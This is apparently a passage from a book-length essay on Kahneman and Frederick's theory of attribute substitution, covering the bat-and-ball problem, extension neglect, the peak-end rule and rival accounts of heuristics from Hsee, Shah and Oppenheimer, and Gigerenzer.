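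The rankings of causes are much weaker evidence of substitution than the Tom W. study, because the rankings should be similar anyway. A person who thinks a cause is important has good reason to donate more to it and to want the government to act. The study of causes had no equivalent of the Tom W. base rates, which should have made the probability and similarity rankings differ. A single feeling could explain all four answers, but a considered view of each cause's importance could explain them equally well.

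### The bat and the ball

If people do substitute one attribute for another, they might still know that they are doing it. Kahneman and Frederick wrote in their 2002 chapter that people answer an easier question "usually without being aware of the substitution," and Kahneman called substitution a "silent process" in the lecture. Most research on this claim uses a puzzle Frederick devised. People are told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and they have to work out the price of the ball.

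A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Asked how much the ball costs, almost everyone first thinks of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Frederick found that 47 of 93 Princeton students and 164 of 293 University of Michigan students gave a wrong answer.

The bat-and-ball puzzle is an awkward example of attribute substitution. Kahneman used it as evidence that people don't check their answers, and did not identify a heuristic attribute. In *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity*, De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013) proposed that people replace the statement that the bat costs $1 more than the ball with the simpler statement that the bat costs $1. That makes the question easier, but people are still judging the same attribute, the price of the ball.

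To find out whether people notice the substitution, De Neys and his colleagues wrote a control problem that actually contains the simpler statement. It says that a magazine and a banana cost $2.90 together and that the magazine costs $2. Each student solved both kinds of problem and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 percent. People who don't notice the substitution should be equally confident in both answers.

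De Neys and his colleagues gave 248 students the bat-and-ball problem and a control problem, according to *Substitution Sensitivity and the Bat-and-Ball Problem*, a replication by Machalani, Gallant and colleagues. Only 21 percent solved the bat-and-ball problem, and nearly all the wrong answers were 10 cents, while 98 percent solved the control. The students who answered 10 cents were significantly less confident in that answer than in their answer to the control problem. De Neys and his colleagues concluded that people who make the error are not "happy fools," because they sense that their answer is questionable.

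The replication, published in 2020, tested 264 students at McGill University and found a drop in confidence of about the same size among those who answered 10 cents. Partial eta squared, which measures the size of an effect relative to the remaining variation, was .23 in the original study and .22 in the replication, as calculated from its published statistics. But half of the McGill students solved the problem, perhaps because some had seen it before.

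The lower confidence is therefore a solid finding, but it is less clear what people are sensing. The bat-and-ball problem contains a more complicated sentence than the control, and that alone might make people less sure. Machalani and colleagues acknowledged that the ratings may not measure sensitivity to substitution. People can also have a vague doubt about an answer without realizing that it answers a different question. So the result is stronger evidence against Kahneman's statement that substituted answers come with high confidence than against his claim that people don't notice the substitution. It may not extend to the Tom W. and Linda problems, because Kahneman thought people have even less reason to doubt their answers there.

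### Why the wrong answer survives

If people have some doubt about 10 cents, it is puzzling that so few correct it. Correcting it may take mental resources they don't have to spare. Johnson, Tubau and De Neys (2014), in *The unbearable burden of executive load on cognitive reflection*, gave 183 students in Barcelona either the standard or the control problem, and had some of them hold a pattern of dots in memory at the same time. The standard problem was solved by 23 percent of students without the dots, 16 percent with an easy pattern, and only 3 percent, or one person out of 30, with a hard pattern. Nearly everyone solved the control problem in every condition, so the dots did not simply make it harder to read and understand a question.

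This fits Kahneman and Frederick's view that the intuitive answer takes little effort and correcting it takes a lot. But people who get the answer wrong are not always hurrying. In *Slower is not always better*, Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues timed 391 students on the three puzzles of Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test, which include the bat-and-ball problem. Students who took longer were only slightly more accurate. On two of the three puzzles, the researchers did not find the expected difference in time between correct answers and intuitive wrong ones. People who answer slowly but wrongly may be looking for a method they don't know or justifying the answer they already have.

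In 2005 Frederick thought that catching the error in the bat-and-ball problem was "tantamount to solving the problem." *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* quotes this remark and argues that numerical ability matters as well. Frederick's later work with Andrew Meyer makes the remark look too optimistic. In 2023 they published 59 studies of the problem, with over 70,000 participants. The cognitive scientist Nick Byrd reports in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* that nearly half of their online participants kept the answer of 10 cents even after being told it was wrong. Raoelison, Janssen and De Neys (2019) had already found, in *Repeated practice and feedback have minimal impact on the bat-and-ball problem*, that most people kept making the error despite repeated problems and simple feedback, though some learned to avoid it.

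*The perks of having second thoughts*, a CUHK Business School article about the 2023 research, describes an experiment in which Meyer and Frederick told one group that a bat cost $100 and a ball cost $10. Another group worked out the prices from a version of the puzzle, and most of them arrived at the same prices. Everyone was then asked whether the prices differed by $100. Hardly anyone in the first group thought they did, but three-quarters of the group that had worked out the prices themselves said that $100 and $10 differ by $100.

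These people were doing the check that Kahneman assumed people skip, and they still got it wrong. Meyer attributes this to the first answer corrupting the later reasoning that would have exposed it. This is a problem for the theory's account of correction, in which System 2 often doesn't check the first answer but would catch the error if it did. Time pressure greatly reduced the number of correct answers, as the theory predicts, but encouraging people to take longer did little to increase it.

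The 2023 studies also suggest that substitution isn't entirely "silent." Byrd reports that one of the experiments suggests most people get 10 cents by subtracting $1 from $1.10, and Meyer and Frederick point out that people are often aware of doing this. People can describe the calculation, but they don't realize that it answers a different question.

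## How many biases does substitution explain?

Kahneman and Frederick claim that three well-known errors have the same cause. People neglect base rates when they predict someone's occupation, the quantity of a good when they price it, and the duration of a painful experience when they look back on it. Researchers had mostly explained these errors separately. Kahneman argued that in each of them people use an average in place of a sum.

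### Sums and averages

The total length of the lines in a drawing is an *extensional attribute*, one that depends on every member of a set. Kahneman's general rule for such attributes is that each member adds something to the total, though the amount can depend on what is already in the set. The thousandth bird that a program rescues may be worth less to a donor than the first, but it should be worth something. The average length of the lines in the drawing is a *prototype attribute*, which describes the typical member of the set.

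Someone who glances at the drawing sees roughly how long a typical line is, but has to work to estimate the total. Kahneman thought this was true of sets in general. In experiments by Michael Posner and Steven Keele, people saw many distorted versions of a shape and came to believe they had often seen the undistorted original, though they never had. If averages come to mind easily and sums do not, averages are obvious candidates for substitution. A *prototype heuristic* is the use of an attribute of the typical member to judge an extensional attribute of the set.

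Representativeness is then one case of attribute substitution among several. The probability that Tom W. studies library science depends partly on how many library science students there are, but his resemblance to a typical library science student does not.

The theory makes two predictions about people who judge a set's total value by the average value of its members. If a set has *n* members, each worth *v*, its total is *nv* and its average is *v*. Doubling the number of members doubles the total but leaves the average unchanged, so these people should ignore the size of the set. Kahneman calls this *extension neglect*. Adding one member worth *w*, where 0 < *w* < *v*, raises the total to *nv* + *w* but lowers the average to (*nv* + *w*)/(*n* + 1), so they should value the larger set less. This violates *monotonicity*, the rule that adding something of positive value cannot reduce the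 total.

Kahneman considered violations of monotonicity the stronger evidence. Complete extension neglect is a very strict prediction, because most educated people know that size matters, and in a large enough study even a few people who respond to it will produce a detectable effect. A violation of monotonicity can occur even if people give size some weight.

### Three red balls or seven

Kahneman illustrated the difference with two urns, one with 70 percent red balls and 30 percent white, and the other with the reverse. Someone draws a sample from one of them, and each urn is equally likely beforehand. Every red ball multiplies the odds on the mostly red urn by .7/.3, or 7/3, and every white ball divides the odds by the same number. After *R* red balls and *W* white ones, the odds are (7/3) raised to the power *R* − *W*, so they depend only on the difference between the two counts.

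| Sample | Red minus white | Probability of the mostly red urn | Proportion of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 red, 0 white | 3 | .93 | 1.00 |
| 4 red, 3 white | 1 | .70 | .57 |
| 7 red, 3 white | 4 | .97 | .70 |

The last sample combines the first two. The second sample also favors the mostly red urn, so adding it to the first raises the probability of that urn from .93 to .97. But it lowers the proportion of red balls, which is the average support per ball. A person who judges by the proportion will therefore be more confident after three red balls than after seven red and three white.

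Kahneman made up these samples. He based his prediction of how people would respond on experiments with similar problems, which he and Tversky reported in 1972 and Dale Griffin and Tversky reported in 1992. The urn problem is useful because its right answer is indisputable, which is not true of most of the other examples.

### Birds, baseball cards and dinnerware

The best-known case of extension neglect in pricing is a 1993 survey by William Desvousges and colleagues. They asked different groups how much their households would pay to keep migratory birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Kahneman suggests that people were pricing the feeling they got from imagining a single bird covered in oil, which doesn't depend on the number of birds. He and Jack Knetsch also found that Toronto residents would pay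 almost as much to clean up the lakes in one small region of Ontario as to clean up all the lakes in the province.

Economists have argued about these results because governments use such surveys to put a value on environmental damage. Defenders of the surveys point to experiments in which people offered more money for larger environmental benefits. Kahneman replied that the increases were far too small to make economic sense. But it is hard to say how much larger they should have been, because a household with $80 to spare for wildlife might give it all to save 2,000 birds and have nothing left for the other 198,000. The bird survey tests only extension neglect, because the birds are all alike and adding more cannot lower the average.

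Violations of monotonicity are harder to excuse in this way. Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, asked 104 students to imagine a clearance sale and say what they would pay for a set of dinnerware. One set had 24 intact pieces. The other had the same 24 plus 8 cups, 2 of them broken, and 8 saucers, 7 of them broken, so it contained 7 more usable pieces. Students who saw only the smaller set offered $33 on average, and those who saw only the larger one offered $23. Students who saw both offered slightly more for the larger set, $32 versus $30.

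John List found the same thing with real money. Traders paid more for ten baseball cards in good condition than for the same ten plus three in poor condition. In a follow-up, relatively inexperienced traders who saw only one set bid an average of $4.05 for the smaller and $1.82 for the larger. Traders who saw both bid $2.89 for the smaller and $3.32 for the larger. Highly experienced traders also bid less for the larger set when they saw it alone, but the difference was much smaller.

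The dinnerware result has partly replicated. In *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations*, Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated three of Hsee's studies with 403 participants. People who saw only one set again offered more for the smaller set than for the larger, by .76 standard deviations compared with .97 in the original. But people who saw both sets did not clearly offer more for the larger one (standardized difference .09, confidence interval −.05 to .23).

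In a talk at the 2025 SIPS conference, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition*, one of the replicators said it was odd that the surprising half of the finding replicated but the obvious half did not, and that the proposed mechanism may therefore be wrong. This is also a problem for Kahneman's explanation, which was that people who see both sets realize that one includes the other and price them accordingly. Seeing both did remove the preference for the smaller set, however. Some people also may not want nine broken pieces to throw away, or cups without saucers. If so, the larger set is not clearly worth more, and the dinnerware is a poorer test of monotonicity than the baseball cards.

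### How long it hurt

An experience can be treated as a set of moments, with its duration as the size of the set. In a study by Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman, patients having a colonoscopy rated their pain every minute and afterward judged how bad the whole procedure had been. The procedures lasted between 4 and 66 minutes, but duration correlated only .03 with the overall judgment. The average of the worst pain and the pain at the end correlated .67 with it. Kahneman calls this pattern the peak-end rule.

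The rule predicts that adding milder pain at the end of a procedure will make patients remember it as less unpleasant. Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman tested this by randomly assigning half of a group of patients to have the instrument left in place, without moving, for about a minute after the examination. The extra minute was uncomfortable but not severely painful, and these patients rated the procedure significantly better than the others did.

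In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had people choose which of two painful experiences to repeat. In one trial, 32 male students held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Told that they would have to repeat one of the trials, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, as did 24 of 37 in a second experiment.

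The details support the explanation. Among the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell during the extra half minute, 17 chose the longer trial. The other 11 split about evenly. Not all of the students had forgotten which trial was longer: 17 identified it correctly, nine reported no difference, and six thought it was the shorter one. One student, on comparing the durations, muttered that the choice "doesn't seem to make much sense." Students' memory of the durations correlated only weakly with their choices (.16).

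Duration neglect is well established. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues combined 174 effect sizes from research on how people judge past experiences in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (2022), and found that duration had essentially no effect. The average of peak and end correlated .58 with overall judgments. Kahneman and his colleagues were more cautious in 1993, when they wrote that duration probably does matter if an experience is much longer or shorter than people expect.

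It is less clear that these judgments come from a prototype. Kahneman wrote that people remember an episode by "a typical moment," but the peak-end rule averages the most intense moment and the last one. The worst moment of a colonoscopy is by definition not typical, and the last need not be typical either. An average of all the moments would better fit the definition of a prototype attribute, and Alaybek and colleagues found that it predicts judgments about as well as the peak-end average.

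An earlier study by Carol Varey and Kahneman supports the peak-end rule. People read discomfort ratings that someone else had supposedly given at five-minute intervals, and judged the series 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8. The plain average barely changes, from 5 to 4.75, but the average of peak and end falls from 8 to 6. The total, which ought to matter most, rises from 15 to 19.

### One version or several

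Most of this evidence comes from between-subjects designs, which Kahneman preferred because they don't reveal what the experimenter is varying. This is especially important in studies of neglect, because asking the same person about 2,000 birds and then about 200,000 strongly suggests that the number of birds matters.

Researchers have run such within-subjects experiments anyway, and Kahneman found the results remarkably consistent. In one, people rated the unpleasantness of sounds that varied in duration and in loudness, from 71 to 80 decibels. Longer sounds got slightly worse ratings, but an extra ten seconds added about the same unpleasantness at every loudness, when it should add more to a loud sound than to a soft one. Kahneman reported the same additive pattern when people judged probabilities from descriptions and base rates, offered money to restore animal species, and rated painful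 pressure. He thought people start from an intuitive judgment of the typical moment or animal, then adjust slightly for the duration or the number of animals.

This is a reasonable explanation, but it makes the theory harder to refute. The theory can now explain complete neglect of size as the use of a prototype heuristic, and a small response to size as the same heuristic followed by a correction. The additive pattern is more specific and could have failed to appear. But people might also produce it by adding up two considerations that the experimenter has drawn to their attention, without starting from a prototype.

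Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, distinguish joint evaluation, in which people compare several options side by side, from separate evaluation, in which they see each option alone. Joint evaluation is better at revealing which option is objectively worth more, but separate evaluation may better predict how much people will enjoy what they get, because someone eating an ice cream is not usually comparing it with another one. Hsee therefore did not think that either was simply the right way to find out what people want. He also pointed out that nobody in the separate condition of the dinnerware study knowingly preferred the worse set. The inconsistency appears only when the experimenter compares the groups.

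In the cold-water experiment, students chose the trial with more pain even though they had all experienced both. Kahneman argued that seeing both options helps only if people notice that one contains the other. Many of the students noticed that one trial was longer, but they did not realize that it was the short trial with more pain added. He distinguished "choosing by liking," in which people take the option they feel better about, from choosing by a rule, such as never taking an option that is plainly worse.

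### Does one pattern mean one process?

Kahneman's main argument for a single explanation was that the rival accounts fit only one task each. Some psychologists attribute the conjunction fallacy to a misunderstanding between experimenter and respondent, but a misunderstanding of the word "probable" cannot explain why people hold their hands in cold water for longer. Other researchers have explained base-rate neglect, insensitivity to the number of birds, or duration neglect in ways that do not apply to the other two, whereas the prototype heuristic covers all four biases.

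That is a good reason to take the prototype heuristic seriously, but it doesn't show that the rival accounts are wrong. Any process that responds to the quality of a thing and not to its amount will produce extension neglect, and will usually violate monotonicity too. People could misread the Linda problem and also have poor memories for duration. The attributes that supposedly replace the sum are also quite different: resemblance to a stereotype, a feeling about a bird, the proportion of red balls, and the average of two moments of pain. Kahneman thought that all of these come from representing a set by its prototype. The experiments mostly show that the judgments are alike, and provide much less evidence that people arrive at them in the same way.

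Hsee's explanation of the dinnerware study is a particular problem for the argument, because it also covers more than one task. According to Hsee, people who see an option alone rely on whatever they can easily evaluate. Few people know what 31 intact pieces of dinnerware are worth, but anyone can see that 31 out of 40 is bad and 24 out of 24 is fine. The prototype heuristic depends on the same ratio, because 31/40 is also the average condition of the pieces. The dinnerware study therefore cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

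In another of Hsee's studies, some students said what they would pay for 8 ounces of ice cream in a 10-ounce cup, and others for 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup. The first group offered $1.66 for the larger serving, which looked skimpy, and the second offered $2.26 for the smaller one, which overflowed. An ounce of ice cream is equally good in either cup, so averaging over the ice cream predicts no difference. The students were evidently comparing the amount of ice cream with the size of the cup. Vonasch and colleagues replicated this effect too, though it was less than half as large as in the original.

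Hsee's explanation could plausibly extend to the bird study, since a person who hears only about 20,000 birds can't tell whether that is a lot. It doesn't work as well for the cold-water study, where the students could compare both trials. So neither explanation accounts for all the cases. But Hsee's explanation counts against only the prototype heuristic, not attribute substitution in general, because people who judge a serving of ice cream by how full the cup is are using an attribute that is easy to evaluate in place of one that isn't.

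### Other ways of saving effort

Some psychologists thought that even the general idea of substitution was too narrow to define a heuristic. Shah and Oppenheimer, in *Heuristics Made Easy* (2008), complained that the word "heuristic" had come to mean almost anything. They defined a heuristic as any method that takes less effort than fully weighing the options. A person who fully weighed the options when choosing a car would multiply the value of every relevant feature of every car by that feature's importance, add up the results for each car, and take the car with the highest total.

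Shah and Oppenheimer identified five ways to make this easier. A person can:

1. look at fewer features, or "cues";
2. use cues whose values are easier to find or remember;
3. simplify the weights, for example by treating every cue as equally important;
4. combine less information, for example by taking the first car that is good enough in every respect without working out an overall score;
5. consider fewer cars.

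Shah and Oppenheimer argued that attribute substitution uses only two of the ways a heuristic can save effort, which are considering fewer cues and using cues that are easier to retrieve. Someone who guesses Tom W.'s field of study from his similarity to a typical student in that field relies on a cue that comes to mind easily and leaves out the base rates. A person who carefully counts the pros and cons of two jobs, giving each the same weight, also saves effort, but does not substitute one attribute for another.

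Anchoring is a heuristic on this account, although Kahneman and Frederick's definition excludes it. The anchor is an easily accessible number, and people adjust from it only until they reach a value that seems acceptable, so they never consider the values beyond that. The original three heuristics of 1974 therefore belong to a single category again, but the category is much looser, since it groups anchoring with procedures as different as counting pros and cons.

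Shah and Oppenheimer's more damaging criticism was that researchers had used the label "attribute substitution" too freely, including in a paper Oppenheimer had co-written. Cass Sunstein had proposed a number of moral heuristics, including a rule to punish betrayals of trust, and had said that attribute substitution was "pervasively involved" in them. About two-thirds of participants did punish betrayals. But Shah and Oppenheimer argued that showing substitution would require evidence that people find it easier to decide whether an act is a betrayal than whether it is wrong, and that betrayal is the only cue they use, and nobody had shown either. They made the same criticism of the "warm glow heuristic," by which people judge something as familiar because they like it. Liking explained only a modest part of the differences in familiarity ratings.

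Asking for evidence that the substitute is easier is fair, because Kahneman and Frederick's definition requires it, but requiring the substitute to be the only cue is too strict. In their theory, people often adjust an intuitive answer, so other information can affect the final judgment even when substitution produced the first one. Still, a weak correlation leaves more to explain than the near-perfect ones in the Tom W. and Linda studies. Shah and Oppenheimer thought even the Linda result provided only "some support" for substitution, because researchers have to rule out other cues that would lead to the same ranking.

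Shah and Oppenheimer also warned against inventing a new heuristic for every cue. Marketing researchers had proposed heuristics such as brand name, country of origin, price and scarcity, and there could be as many of these as there are things to notice about a product. The same criticism could be made of Kahneman's "relative strength heuristic" for basketball games. But Shah and Oppenheimer admitted that their framework does not explain why some cues come to mind more easily than others, so it does not fill the main gap in Kahneman's theory.

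### Rules for search, stopping and decision

Gigerenzer, who had asked for models of heuristics that could turn out to be false, built some with Peter Todd and the ABC Research Group. They called them *fast-and-frugal heuristics*. Each one has rules for the order in which to look for information, when to stop looking, and how to reach a decision from what has been found.

Suppose someone has to say which of two cars is faster. With the heuristic called Take the Best, they first check the cue that best predicts speed, perhaps engine power. If the cars differ on it, they stop and choose the more powerful one. If not, they go on to the next best cue. A variant called Minimalist has the same rules for stopping and deciding, but the person checks the cues in random order. With another variant, Take the Last, they start with the cue that decided their previous comparison.

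Shah and Oppenheimer thought Gigerenzer's program and Kahneman's were more alike than their long quarrel suggested, since both describe people making judgments from very little information, sometimes a single cue. The recognition heuristic, in which people judge by whether they recognize something, is close to availability. The main difference is how specific each theory's predictions are. A researcher who knows the cues and their order can predict which option someone using Take the Best will choose and where they will stop searching, then compare this with the information people actually look up. Attribute substitution has no rule for the order of search.

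People may not follow fast-and-frugal heuristics, even though the rules are exact. Take the Best requires people to know which cues are the most valid, but Shah and Oppenheimer cited a good deal of evidence that people have trouble learning this. Critics of the recognition heuristic had also argued that people who recognize something usually know other things about it, so it is hard to tell whether recognition is the only cue they use. And most fast-and-frugal heuristics are for choosing between alternatives or inferring which has more of something. For example, Take the Best can predict which car a person will call faster, but it was not designed to predict how much they will pay to save 20,000 birds.
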